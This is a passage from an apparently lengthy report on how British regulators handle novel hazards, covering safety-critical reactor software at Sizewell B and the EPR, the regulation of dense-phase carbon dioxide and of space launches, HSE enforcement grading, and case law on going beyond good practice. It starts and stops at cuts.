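For the rest, the inspectors used a "special case procedure", which Hunns and Wainwright (1992) described in *Software-based protection for Sizewell B*. It applied to equipment whose reliability nobody could demonstrate by the usual methods. The operator had to support its case with several separate lines of evidence. As Littlewood and colleagues describe the procedure, inspectors typically looked for:

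- the use of accepted international standards and a quality assurance plan;
- correct requirements, with every feature of the design traceable to one of them;
- checks and tests by people independent of the designers;
- a full programme of tests on the system as part of the plant;
- sound arrangements for changing the software and hardware later;
- an independent examination of the finished product, including analysis of the code and tests with realistic sequences of signals.

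Nuclear Electric, which was building the station, also had to show that the code in the machines matched the code the programmers had written. Ward (1993) called part of the work a "rigorous retrospective static analysis", an examination of the finished program without running it. Welbourne quotes a total of 250 person-years of effort, or one person-year for every 400 lines.

The other safeguard was a secondary protection system that did not use computers. It was in the design by 1989, so it may have been the designers' idea rather than the inspectors'. The computer system covered all faults, while the secondary system covered only what a minister called the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). The secondary system used "established United Kingdom technology", according to *Sizewell B*, a 1991 answer in Hansard.

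The operator claimed that the computer system would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands and that, for the most frequent faults, both systems would fail together no more than once in 10 million demands. If a fault occurred once a year, the computer system alone would leave the reactor unprotected about once in 10,000 years, and both systems together about once in 10 million years. A fault that occurs only once in 10,000 years needs less protection, because the computer system alone would leave the reactor unprotected against it about once in 100 million years.

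Some specialists thought this still relied too much on software. In January 1993, the British Computer Society wrote in an open letter to the inspectors that it was "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines, and suggested upgrading the hard-wired system (Wilkie 1993, *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell*). Nuclear Electric replied that its overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. This was true for frequent faults, for which there was a second system, but the reply was weaker for rare ones.

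According to Hansard (1990), Nuclear Electric was testing a prototype for Sizewell B, none of whose hardware would go into the reactor, and the inspectors would not let the company load fuel until they had approved the safety case for the complete protection system. In 1991 a minister said the inspectors wanted a robust demonstration of "excellence of production", independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to production. Hansard's *Sizewell B* also records that the inspectors had published their requirements for the software. The station began generating in February 1995, according to ONR (2025).

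Littlewood and colleagues describe a two-part test for deciding whether a computer-based safety system was good enough. The system had to be reliable enough to keep the plant's risk tolerable, and the operator had to have reduced the chance of failure so far as was reasonably practicable. For the first part, the operator could vary the assumed reliability in its risk analysis and find the lowest figure at which the plant still met its targets. For the second, nobody could calculate how much an extra check or a better programming method would reduce the risk. Without that figure they could not calculate a proportion factor, so inspectors had to rely on accepted good practice and engineering judgement.

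The study group said that ALARP was difficult to apply to software and recommended guidance on it. One difficulty is that an independent check that finds no errors gives people better reason to trust the software but doesn't make it any safer. The group thought that safety cases should deal explicitly with this kind of confidence. It noted that the British experience had been very expensive for the "rather modest integrity" that the regulator accepted. At Sizewell B, the inspectors had settled for a limited claim supported by a great deal of evidence.

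### The EPR and its missing back-up

By 2009, France had been using computers in the protection systems of its 1,300-megawatt reactors for years. The next dispute in Britain was about the EPR, a French reactor design from EDF and AREVA that relied on computers throughout. HSE's nuclear inspectors reviewed it under Generic Design Assessment, a process for examining a design in steps before construction. The companies asked the inspectors to assess the same control systems as at Flamanville 3 in France.

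The design used two computer platforms for protection, Teleperm XS and SPPA-T2000, both originally developed by the same company. In HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, an inspector called the arrangement overly complex and raised several significant concerns. Less important systems could send signals that affected the main protection system, whereas British practice let information flow only out of it. The control room had no displays or manual controls of the highest safety class. The inspector also thought the companies' reliability claims would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate".

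The companies claimed that the main platform would fail no more than once in 100,000 demands. Nuclear standards and guidance, including French guidance, limited such claims to one failure in 10,000 demands. For the two platforms together, they claimed one failure in a billion demands, a hundred times better than the claim at Sizewell B, where one of the two systems did not use computers. The companies could not support these figures, but when they tried more modest ones in their risk analysis, the estimated risk rose close to or above the upper levels in the inspectors' numerical targets.

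On 16 April 2009, HSE raised a formal Regulatory Issue, a step it used for significant safety concerns that could prevent a successful assessment. It asked the companies to determine whether a hardware-based back-up was reasonably practicable, "as provided on OL3, AP1000 and Sizewell B". OL3 is Olkiluoto 3, an EPR in Finland, and the AP1000 is an American design. The inspector reasoned that if the Finnish plant had such a back-up, it was probably reasonably practicable, and necessary for a plant meant to meet modern international standards. The inspector argued from precedent and did not calculate a proportion factor. The argument was hard for the companies to answer because one of the precedents was their own design.

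The companies agreed to add a non-computerised system and to reduce their claims for the other two.

| System | Claim before the issue | Claim after it |
|---|---|---|
| Main computer platform, Teleperm XS | 1 failure in 100,000 demands | 1 in 10,000 |
| Second computer platform, SPPA-T2000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Non-computerised back-up | None in the design | 1 in 1,000 |
| All of them together, if fully independent | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

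The last row is the product of the separate claims. With the back-up, the claimed reliability of the combination was no higher than before, but no single computer system had to exceed the accepted limit, and one of the systems would not share the weaknesses of software. Multiplying the claims is valid only if the systems fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues had already warned that claims of complete independence between different software systems "are not believable". A hard-wired back-up makes independence easier to defend but does not prove it.

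The back-up was to act automatically and, after 30 minutes, let operators bring the plant to a safe state by hand. Its manual controls would connect directly to the switchgear. The companies also agreed to make communication from the main protection system one-way and to justify any exceptions case by case.

The inspectors said that this promise met their main concerns "in principle" and let the design proceed to the next step. ONR's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011) concluded that the companies had addressed the concerns about the overall arrangement of the systems. But the companies still had to settle several points before nuclear construction could begin, including how different the back-up was from the computers, whether the combined reliability figures were justified, and how much independent testing the main system needed. In its final summary of the whole assessment,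 ONR reported that the companies had addressed all 31 issues it had published in 2011.

The non-computerised back-up could itself be new. At Hinkley Point C in Somerset, where EDF is building EPRs, it uses a platform called UNICORN, which was designed specifically for the station and which ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2024) describes as "a first of a kind". In September 2024, ONR's inspectors checked whether the project had learned from problems in one round of tests before starting the next. The main computer system was also going through functional tests in Germany that year, and ONR (2024) noted that testing played a significant role in that system's safety justification. A back-up is useful because it differs from the main system, but a different technology may have to be proven separately.

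### Carbon dioxide capture and storage

Carbon capture projects collect carbon dioxide from industry and store it underground or use it. They handle it near or above its critical pressure of about 74 bar, more than 70 times atmospheric pressure, where it behaves much like a liquid. Engineers call this the dense phase, or the supercritical state if the temperature is also above about 31°C.

Carbon dioxide is not a dangerous substance under COMAH, so holding a large amount of it does not bring a site under those regulations. But in June 2011 HSE concluded that it could cause a major accident if released at or above its critical pressure. HSE's *Major hazard potential of carbon capture utilisation and storage*, updated in April 2026, describes how a sudden loss of pressure can cause explosive decompression and throw debris. The escaping fluid becomes extremely cold and can make steel brittle.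 It can also form a cloud that stays near the ground, hides the way out and displaces oxygen. HSE is concerned about the consequences of such an accident, though it expects one to be very unlikely where operators control the risks properly.

Much of what an operator would need to know is still uncertain. HSE lists gaps in knowledge about how a large release would behave and spread, how far people should be from the equipment, and how to design and operate the plant and pipelines. It requires companies to keep working on all three. Industry is running large-scale release experiments to test its computer models, and HSE uses the results to help judge whether operators have adequate controls.

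The oil and gas industry has long experience of pipelines, wells and offshore platforms, so its practice was the obvious one to borrow. But HSE warns that the industry's standards "may not always be sufficient". A carbon dioxide pipeline needs particular attention to cracks that spread along the pipe, to corrosion, and to solid hydrates that may form inside it. Dedicated standards are still developing, so operators have to provide engineering justification where standards are lacking. HSE also tells operators to set separation distances with the toxicity thresholds it uses for land-use planning, even though such planning rules do not apply offshore.

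The law took much longer to cover carbon capture than the technical advice did. In its response to a consultation on new regulations, HSE (2026) explained that the existing rules for offshore work and pipelines dealt mainly with oil and gas and did not clearly apply to carbon capture. Under a 2013 order, HSE's offshore authority extended to storing and injecting carbon dioxide as a gas, but not in other phases, including the dense phase, which HSE had found in 2011 could cause a major accident. The gap lasted almost 15 years, probably because there was little to regulate. When HSE consulted in the summer of 2025, no carbon capture pipeline was operating in the UK, although the government had announced £21.7bn for two groups of projects.

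HSE proposed to bring the new industry under the existing oil and gas regimes. Of the 77 people and organisations that responded, 40 supported making carbon dioxide a "dangerous fluid" in pipeline law, and very few opposed it. Under this classification, a company must notify HSE before building or using a pipeline, write a major accident prevention document and make emergency arrangements. It must also fit emergency shutdown valves to risers, the vertical pipes that connect larger pipelines to offshore installations. The local authority must have an emergency plan.

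Nine respondents argued that the need for a valve should depend on the risk, not on a fixed pipe diameter of 40 mm. HSE went ahead with its proposals, so the valve is compulsory on every riser the rule covers, and an operator cannot leave it out by arguing gross disproportion. The new regulations came into force on 6 April 2026, as announced in HSE's bulletin *Public consultation response*. They also extend the offshore safety case regime to carbon dioxide storage.

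HSE had little evidence about costs and estimated them from oil and gas pipelines. It put the cost of writing a major accident prevention document at about £28,000. Twelve respondents thought this was too low, and four gave figures of between £40,000 and £200,000. HSE raised its estimate by 25%, to about £35,000, still below all four figures. Most respondents answered "don't know" to the questions on cost. An operator that tried to use a cost-benefit analysis to reject a safety measure would face the same shortage of data.

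HSE has so far decided which regime the industry belongs in. Whether a particular operator has done enough is a separate decision that depends on its safety case. HSE says installations and pipelines carrying dense-phase carbon dioxide must meet safety expectations equivalent to those for oil and gas.

### Space launches

A spaceflight regulator separate from HSE licenses rockets under the Space Industry Act 2018. The Civil Aviation Authority now holds that role. The regulator must be satisfied that an applicant has reduced the risks of its activities to ALARP, and must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* sets out a method for both decisions. The document appears to be a draft from about 2020, before the detailed regulations were final, so the method in use may have changed since.

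The draft takes most of its approach from HSE, including the Edwards test, the tolerability framework and the criteria for recognising good practice. Where launch standards are missing or do not fully apply, the applicant must fall back on the Edwards test.

Some of the sacrifices are specific to rockets. An operator can protect people on the ground by changing the launch direction, or by turning the rocket partway through its flight to avoid a populated area. Either change may reduce the payload the rocket can carry, and the draft allows the operator to count this loss as part of the sacrifice.

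Britain had very little launch experience to help it judge an acceptable level of risk, so the draft compares other countries' limits. These include limits on expected casualties, meaning the average number of people a launch would harm.

| Country | Expected casualties per launch | Individual risk |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million per mission |
| France | 1 in 50,000 | None given |
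| Australia | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million per mission and 1 in 100,000 per year |

France's limit for launches is five times stricter than those of the other two countries, although all three allow 1 in 10,000 for a re-entry. Australia's annual limit for an individual is ten times stricter than HSE's upper limit for members of the public. The draft keeps HSE's boundaries for individual risk and uses both HSE's criteria and the foreign limits to set indicative thresholds for societal risk.

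To find out whether a particular rocket meets a borrowed limit, the operator must estimate how often the rocket will fail and where the pieces will land, but a new rocket has few or no flights on which to base the estimate. The draft deals with this mainly by calling for more rigorous arguments as the initial risk rises. It does not call for a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

The regulator uses HSE's three regions of risk to decide how closely to examine a case. It accepts a broadly acceptable risk if nothing in the engineering or operation causes concern, and it may refuse the applicant if the risk is intolerable. For risks in between, it checks, for example, that the applicant started with the safest option rather than the cheapest, and that it considered adopting part of a measure when the whole was not reasonably practicable.

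The draft makes public concern a formal part of the decision, whereas HSE generally told duty holders to leave it out of their assessments. The regulator considers how familiar people are with a risk, whether those who bear it also benefit, and whether they trust the people managing it. It also considers the effect on neighbouring countries.

### Which measures recur

All three cases involved borrowed standards, but the regulators asked for very different amounts of extra protection and proof.

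| Measure | Reactor protection | Carbon dioxide | Space launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed standards | IEC 880 and foreign experience | Oil and gas rules, and HSE's toxicity thresholds | HSE's ALARP method and foreign risk limits |
| Independent checks | Required for the design, the code and the tests | Verification and well examination schemes, as for oil and gas | Assessment by the regulator |
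| Back-up or shut-off | A protection system without computers | Emergency shutdown valves on larger risers | No particular system |
| Proof in stages | Prototype tests, then approval before construction or fuel loading | Release experiments, then notification and a safety case | A safety case before a licence |
| Research | Joint programmes by industry and regulator | A continuing duty on companies to close gaps in knowledge | No specific duty |

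The differences arise partly because the nuclear reports deal with particular designs, while the spaceflight draft describes a general method. A launch licence might well contain more specific demands. The scale of the possible accident probably matters too. A reactor's protection system is the main defence against a release of radioactivity, so inspectors had good reason to ask for a second system that would not fail in the same way.

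ONR has since turned several of these measures into a general rule for equipment without reliability data. Under ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, the operator should examine all the relevant scientific and technical issues and review precedents from comparable circumstances. Complex equipment may also need an independent third-party assessment, and the operator should periodically review new information and good practice. None of this requires a figure for the probability of failure, so the operator can do it all even when a cost-benefit analysis would be guesswork.

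### How practice forms and novelty ends

The non-computerised back-up shows how one project's precaution can become normal practice. Sizewell B was designed with one. In 2009, HSE cited Sizewell B and two other designs as evidence that the EPR should probably have one too. Under ONR's 2023 guide, if the most important safety functions need more than one kind of system and one of them uses computers, another should not. ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Control and Instrumentation for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) found that a hardware-based secondary system gave this Chinese design adequate diversity. Designers can therefore see what inspectors will expect before they draw up a control system.

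This is in slight tension with HSE's rule that inspectors should not enforce one company's "best practice" on another. HSE formally followed the rule in the EPR case, because it asked the companies to examine whether a back-up was reasonably practicable rather than ordering them to fit one. But three precedents made it difficult for the companies to say no. In an industry that builds few plants, a few examples can be as influential as a written standard is elsewhere.

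Written standards can also come out of a difficult project. After the dispute at Darlington, the Canadian designer, operator and regulator agreed detailed software standards, which engineers then applied to a reactor of the same type in Korea. According to Brazendale (1995), successful operation and written good practice had made computers more widely acceptable in safety roles in the process industries by the mid-1990s. Companies were by then using them for emergency shutdown and for fire and gas detection. By contrast, Parliament brought carbon dioxide under an established regime before the industry had much experience.

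Research can continue long after the first approval. The study group of 1998 wanted the people involved in licensing Sizewell B to record what they had learned while they still remembered it. HSE's 2009 report on the EPR mentions research on how to justify software that a tool generates from diagrams. The forum behind that work, which includes operators and regulators, still funds studies of how much evidence simple "smart" devices need, according to Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition*. Such questions are easier to settle when no construction schedule depends on the answer.

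A technology can become familiar without becoming much easier to prove safe. In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues described one failure in 10,000 demands as the limit on what could be claimed for safety software, and called for research into what would justify a stronger claim. ONR's 2023 guide still gives that figure as the best anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. In those 25 years, inspectors and designers learned far more about what evidence to ask for and which back-up to provide, but they did not remove the uncertainty that made the back-up necessary.

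## Can measures beyond good practice be enforced?

Inspectors can enforce a measure that no published standard contains, because the statutory duty covers everything reasonably practicable. But they usually start with milder action than they would after a breach of a published standard. For a time, HSE's policy was also not to compel operators to reduce some risks of very large accidents. The courts have protected employers who followed a recognised standard, though those cases involved nothing like a refinery or a reactor.

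### The legal status of good practice

Relevant good practice "has no legal basis", as ONR tells its inspectors, so a court decides for itself what was reasonably practicable. It is likely to find the regulator's opinion persuasive, but it could acquit an operator that ignored a guidance note and controlled the risk in another way, or convict one that followed the note when it could reasonably have done more. The main exception is an Approved Code of Practice, which has special legal status.

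The tolerability framework is also separate from the legal duty. According to ONR, a risk can be unacceptable even when the duty holder has done everything reasonably practicable, and broadly acceptable even when the duty holder has not. An operator therefore cannot defend itself against a charge just by citing a low risk figure.

HSE's *Enforcement Policy Statement* (2015) requires inspectors to tell duty holders which actions they need to take to comply with the law and which are only advice "to achieve good practice". HSE seems to use "good practice" here to mean something above the legal minimum, which is not how it uses the term elsewhere. Whichever meaning HSE intends, an inspector who wants to compel a further measure must be prepared to say that the law requires it.

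### The burden of proof

Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* makes enforcement easier for the regulator. If the charge is a failure to do something so far as is reasonably practicable, the accused must prove that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done". The prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the employer exposed people to a risk, but the employer then has to prove its defence only on the balance of probabilities.

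In 1975 an MP asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable as part of their statutory duty (Hansard, 1975). This is particularly true of major hazard operators, which often have to write down their reasoning long before any trial. They also know their plant better than a prosecutor does.

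The burden of proof matters most when the facts are uncertain. In the earlier invented example, the proportion factor for a shut-off system ranged from 0.46 to 46, depending on how often the accident would happen. If the prosecution had to prove that the system was reasonably practicable, it would probably fail because the range is so wide. Under section 40, the operator has to prove that the system was not reasonably practicable, so the uncertainty counts against the operator.

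It is less clear who would bear the burden of proof in a prosecution under COMAH. Section 40 applies to duties qualified by words such as "reasonably practicable", and the COMAH duty to take "all measures necessary" has no such words, though HSE interprets it in much the same way. The Environment Agency's *Control of major accident hazards COMAH offences* treats a failure to take all measures necessary as an offence in its own right, and describes COMAH as the most appropriate regime for major accidents. HSE can generally also act under the 1974 Act, where section 40 clearly applies.

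### Notices when the missing measure is hard to name

Inspectors can make a company change something without a trial. They can serve an improvement notice, which gives the company a fixed period to remedy a breach of the law, or a prohibition notice, which stops an activity. Ignoring either notice is a criminal offence.

An inspector can issue a prohibition notice without a breach of the law. Under HSE's enforcement policy, the inspector needs only to believe that the activity carries a risk of serious personal injury, or that the measures against a major hazard are seriously deficient. In principle, an inspector could therefore stop a plant that met every published standard. But stopping a plant is a drastic way to get one extra valve fitted, and it would be hard to justify if everyone agreed that the accident was very unlikely.

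To issue an improvement notice, an inspector must believe that the duty holder is breaking the law, which normally requires considering whether the duty holder could reasonably have done more. With an unfamiliar hazard, the inspector may be confident that the risk is too high but not know how to reduce it. In *Drafting notices*, part of its legal guidance for inspectors, HSE says that the existence of a risk "should be sufficient to uphold the notice" if the known facts call for an improvement but the missing step is difficult to identify.

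HSE's reasoning again depends on the burden of proof. A duty holder can appeal to an employment tribunal against a notice, but it must prove its case there, as it would under section 40 in a criminal trial. HSE relies on the House of Lords' 1968 decision in *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan* and on a 1992 ruling that a different burden in appeals against prohibition notices would be "inelegant, if not absurd".

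This is HSE's own view of the law, and a tribunal might expect more from the inspector. The duty holder must also be able to understand how to comply, so HSE tells inspectors to set out the necessary measures in a schedule to the notice or as guidance in a covering letter. Inspectors must leave the duty holder free to reach the same standard in another way, and must allow at least 21 days for an improvement. An inspector who can't name any measure would struggle to write such a notice, even if the law would support it.

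### How HSE grades standards

Inspectors use HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* (2013) to decide how strongly to respond, including at COMAH sites. They first judge the actual risk from what the duty holder is doing, then the "benchmark" risk that would remain if the duty holder met the relevant standard. The difference is the "risk gap", which can be extreme, substantial, moderate or nominal.

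HSE gives the example of a lathe with an unguarded rotating bar, where the actual risk is a probable serious injury. If the employer guarded the bar as the regulations require, nobody could touch it, so the benchmark is no likelihood of serious injury. The gap between the actual risk and the benchmark is therefore extreme.

The inspector then considers the authority of the standard that the duty holder has failed to meet. HSE has three grades:

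- A **defined** standard is a minimum set by an Act, regulations, an order or an Approved Code of Practice. The conditions of a licence also count.
- An **established** standard is a code or technical standard linked to legislation, or a published or commonly known level of performance that HSE, industry or another body interprets as necessary to meet a general duty.
- An **interpretative** standard is one that HSE's specialists put forward but have not made generally available, or one that an inspector works out from first principles.

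HSE's *Enforcement decision*, which gives further guidance on using the model, confirms that when inspectors can find no legal standard or guidance, they should work from first principles and class the result as interpretative. A measure beyond good practice will nearly always be interpretative, because if HSE had published it as necessary to meet the general duty, it would be an established standard and also good practice.

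The grade affects the response that HSE initially expects:

| Risk gap | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Improvement notice, and consider prosecution | Improvement notice, and consider prosecution | Improvement notice |
| Substantial | Improvement notice | Improvement notice | Letter or inspection form |
| Moderate | Improvement notice | Letter or inspection form | Letter or inspection form |
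| Nominal | Verbal warning | Verbal warning | Verbal warning |

HSE therefore responds less strongly at first when an operator has not taken a measure that goes beyond published practice. If the gap is substantial, an operator can expect a notice for falling short of a published standard, but a letter for leaving out an unpublished measure. Even when the gap is extreme, the model does not prompt the inspector to consider prosecution over an unpublished measure. HSE says that in practice, prosecution without an earlier warning will involve high risk and an extreme failure to meet "an explicit or clearly defined standard".

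HSE's justification is proportionality. It expects firmer action against a company that ignores a well-known standard than against one that had very little guidance to follow. That reasoning is fair to a small employer that could not have known what HSE wanted, but it is less convincing for the operator of a unique plant, which may be the only organisation able to work out what the plant needs.

The way HSE measures likelihood may weaken the response further. The model has only four levels: probable, possible, remote, and nil or negligible. If a measure would reduce the chance of a disastrous explosion from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100,000, an inspector might reasonably call both figures "remote", and the model would then show no gap. HSE has a separate table for accidents with multiple casualties, which it says inspectors should generally use for major hazards that threaten people outside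 the site, but that table has the same four levels of likelihood.

### How a weak response can become stronger

The table gives only the initial expectation. The inspector then considers the duty holder's record, which can move the response up or down by one level. Earlier enforcement on the same issue, including letters and verbal warnings, counts against the duty holder. A duty holder that ignores a letter about an unpublished measure may receive a notice next time. If it ignores the notice, HSE would normally expect to prosecute, whatever the original grade of the standard. HSE also expects to prosecute when a breach of the law has caused a death.

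The model is not binding either. HSE describes it as a framework that does not determine the outcome of any case, and inspectors can depart from it if they record their reasons.

Inspectors may find it easier to make an operator look for further measures than to make it adopt them. HSE treats the duty to submit a safety case or assess risks as a separate kind of requirement, which inspectors can enforce without establishing a risk gap. If the law defines the requirement and the operator's submission is missing or seriously inadequate, the expected response is an improvement notice. An inspector who suspects that a site needs more protection, but cannot say what kind, could therefore serve a notice because the operator has not shown that it looked properly for further measures. HSE would not usually prosecute for this failure alone.

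Regulators have more power when a company needs their permission. HSE then bases its response on the risk gap and how far the company has departed from its permission, not on the grade of the standard. For an extreme or substantial gap, HSE may revoke or refuse the permission or issue a direction. If the company has fully complied with its permission, the model's expected response is nil, although HSE may need to review the permission itself.

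The best time to ask for an unusual measure is therefore before the regulator gives permission. Once a measure is a condition of a licence, it is a defined standard, even if no other company in the country has to adopt it. HSE's nuclear inspectors had similar leverage when they asked for a non-computerised back-up for the EPR, because the companies needed a successful assessment. Regulators have less leverage over a COMAH site that is already operating.

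ONR can also look beyond legal compliance in enforcement and permissioning decisions. It considers the duty holder's record, the public interest and the effect on risks at other sites. It does not weigh national questions such as the need for electricity or decarbonisation, because it believes it has no authority to do so.

### Large accidents that pose little risk to each person

HSE's guidance stresses accidents that could kill many people. But while its COMAH circular, SPC/Permissioning/37, was in force, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk.

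At the site described earlier, the worst accident would kill 2,000 neighbours and has a 1 in 2 million chance of happening each year. That is an average of 0.001 deaths a year, or 0.02 over 20 years. At £2m per death, preventing the accident for those 20 years is worth £40,000. A measure that did this for £30,000 would have a proportion factor of 0.75, so even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour it. Under the policy, however, HSE would only have asked the operator to adopt it voluntarily, because each neighbour's risk was already broadly acceptable.

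The policy restricted HSE's inspectors but did not change the operator's legal duty. Under the companion HID circular, that duty extended to measures justified by societal risk alone. The two circulars are consistent if HSE thought the law required such measures but chose not to enforce them. A court would not have had to follow HSE's policy, and might well have found the £30,000 measure reasonably practicable.

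HSE did not explain the policy in the circular, but one likely reason is the quality of the evidence. According to the circular, R2P2 contained Britain's only adopted criterion for societal risk, and HSE's screening tools could give only a rough indication. HSE may not have wanted to defend a notice based on such figures before a tribunal. The policy also affected fewer measures than it might seem to, because a measure that prevents a large accident usually reduces the risk to the nearest residents or workers as well. If one of those people faced more than a broadly acceptable risk, the inspector could rely on that individual risk instead.

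HSE withdrew the circular without naming a replacement, so it is unclear whether inspectors still follow this approach. HSE's enforcement policy is stricter about the most extreme cases. Under that policy, some risks that cannot be reduced, particularly in the major hazard sectors, may be too serious to permit, whatever the consequences of stopping the activity.

### Marshall: a rare danger and a customary method

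The courts have considered several times whether an employer should have done more than was usual in its industry. The Court of Appeal's *Marshall v. Gotham Co. Ld* (1952) concerned a gypsum mine where marl fell from the roof and killed a workman. It fell because of a slickenside, a smooth surface within the rock along which a mass can slip without warning. Regulations required the owner to make the roof secure so far as was reasonably practicable. The mine had a system of testing the roof by tapping it, but did not prop it up.

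The case reached the House of Lords as *Marshall v Gotham Co. Ld* (1954), where the judges had to decide whether the owner should have used props. They found for the owner because the danger was rare, propping was not customary in such mines, and props would have been expensive without giving complete protection. Lord Reid thought an employer must take a practicable precaution unless it would be unreasonable to do so in all the circumstances.

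*Marshall* helps an operator that has followed the custom of its industry and faces a rare danger. But the judges also weighed the cost of the props against the protection the props would have given, so custom alone did not decide the case. The roof fall killed one man, and weighing the same factors might have led to a different decision if an equally rare event could have killed hundreds.

### Baker: following an official code

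The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) is the clearest example of the protection that a published standard gives employers. Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, when she was 15. For 18 years she was exposed to noise of about 85 decibels, and she suffered slight hearing loss. The recommended limit in a 1972 government code was 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. Because sound energy doubles with every 3 decibels, the code allowed about three times the sound energy she was exposed to.

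The code warned that its limit was not guaranteed to remove all risk, because some people are more susceptible than others. The trial judge found that by 1976 an employer could have researched how large the remaining risk was. He still rejected Mrs Baker's claim, because he thought that expecting an ordinary employer to ignore clear official guidance would set too high a standard. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision and held that her employer should have provided ear protection by January 1978. A majority of the Supreme Court found for the employers.

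The Supreme Court took its negligence test from two older cases. An employer can generally rely on a recognised practice that others have followed for a substantial period without mishap, unless the practice is "clearly bad" or the employer has "greater than average knowledge of the risks". The employer must also keep reasonably up to date, but a court should be slow to blame it for not "ploughing a lone furrow".

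The exception for greater knowledge could matter greatly to a leading company in a new industry. The trial judge applied it to two larger groups, whose managers understood the danger of noise below 90 decibels by early 1983. He admitted it seemed unattractive to treat companies with safety departments more harshly than those that "wallow in relative ignorance". Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment for the majority, thought the judge had not applied the exception in the sense intended. A company therefore does not necessarily lose the protection of a recognised standard just because it takes safety more seriously than its competitors.

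*Baker* is the best authority for an operator that wants to stop at good practice, but a major hazard operator would struggle to rely on it. The 1972 code gave employers a figure they could reasonably treat as acceptable, whereas HSE and ONR warn that good practice may be only a starting point where hazards are high or novel. A new technology also has no practice that companies have followed for a substantial period without mishap. Finally, *Baker* was a civil claim for compensation, partly under the Factories Act 1961, so it did not directly decide what the 1974 Act requires.

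Lord Mance also remarked in his judgment that gross disproportion is "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Elliott and Appleby, in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, point out that the two dissenting judges referred to the gross disproportion test, and that none of the judges in *Marshall* had used the phrase. Lord Oaksey asked there only whether the precautions were "disproportionate" to the risk. If a court adopted that wording, further measures would be harder to enforce. The shut-off system in the invented example costs 4.6 times the value of the harm it prevents, so an operator could probably refuse to install it under a simple disproportion test, even where people already face a high risk.

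### Tangerine: which risks count

A few months after *Baker*, the Court of Appeal considered the 1974 Act itself in *R v Tangerine Confectionery*. New Law Journal's *Risky business* (2011) reported that an employee had died after becoming trapped in a machine for making jelly beans. The court heard the company's appeal against its conviction together with an appeal by Veolia, a waste company, and dismissed both.

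The companies' cases raised the question of whether an employer is responsible for a danger it could not have foreseen. The court followed *Baker* and held that foreseeability is relevant both to "safety" in section 2 and to "risk" in section 3, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Controlled risks*. But an employer has to look beyond obvious dangers. What is reasonably practicable then depends mainly on how foreseeable the injury is, how serious it would be, and what the suggested precautions would involve.

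In a passage quoted in The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine*, Lord Justice Hughes also confirmed that an employer can commit these offences without injuring anyone. A regulator could therefore prosecute a major hazard operator before an accident, although HSE's enforcement model makes this unlikely if the complaint is about an unpublished measure.

The prosecution doesn't have to start by naming the missing measure either. *Sweet tangerine* (Solicitors Journal, 2011) explains that under *R v Chargot*, an earlier House of Lords decision, the prosecution must prove that the employer did not achieve the result described in section 2 or 3. In *Chargot*, a dumper truck driver had died without witnesses, and nobody knew exactly how the accident happened. Once the prosecution has proved a material risk, the employer must show under section 40 that it could not reasonably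 have done more.

For a new technology, the argument is therefore likely to be about whether the risk was foreseeable. HSE's precautionary approach allows inspectors to act on a plausible explanation of how serious harm might occur, but in *Chargot*, Lord Hope said the Act is aimed at material risks that "any reasonable person would appreciate". A danger that a few specialists suspect, and others dispute, might justify a regulator in asking questions but fail to persuade a jury. If the company's own staff had written about the danger, the company would find it much harder to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

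These leading cases all began with harm to individual workers. None of them required a court to decide whether a major hazard operator that had fully followed relevant good practice should have adopted a further measure. ONR says that a court's ruling in such a case would effectively define good practice for those circumstances.

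## Does the expectation demand too much?

In November 2025, a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton reported that Britain was the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. It blamed much of this on regulation, including the way regulators and companies apply ALARP. Its final report, the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, argues in detail that British safety regulation demands too much. The taskforce showed fairly convincingly that the nuclear industry takes some precautions that do very little good, but it did not show that the law requires them. Its best evidence is about small routine doses of radiation, not large accidents.

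### A ratchet with no clear end

The Taskforce complained that companies and regulators had concentrated on "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable", so that ALARP sometimes worked as a ratchet. It had already criticised "a culture of risk aversion irrespective of cost" in its interim report (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025). It did not object to ALARP as a principle, and it credited the nuclear sector with an excellent safety record.

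The ratchet starts when one company builds a plant with a better safeguard. Its safety case becomes evidence of what is possible, designers and inspectors start to treat the safeguard as relevant good practice, and the next company has to start from there. Demands can rise this way even when the risk has not. HSE tells its staff that ALARP does not mean raising standards continually or adopting every possible control, which should prevent this. But the Taskforce found that designers often read ONR's guidance for inspectors as a list of requirements, because they expect compliance to be the smoothest route to approval. Some people in the industry call the guidance "regulatory" good practice.

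Companies also have little reason to resist. A company that thinks its risks are already ALARP often expects arguing with the inspector to take more effort than adding another control. Some newcomers fear that arguing would damage their reputation with regulators. Inspectors may call a design inadequate without explaining what would be adequate, because they regard that as the company's job.

No level of risk is low enough for a company to be sure it has finished reducing it, because the legal duty continues even below ONR's lower objectives. The Taskforce considered a "safe harbour", a fixed level at which a risk would automatically count as ALARP, but decided that a presumption would be enough.

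### The radiation targets

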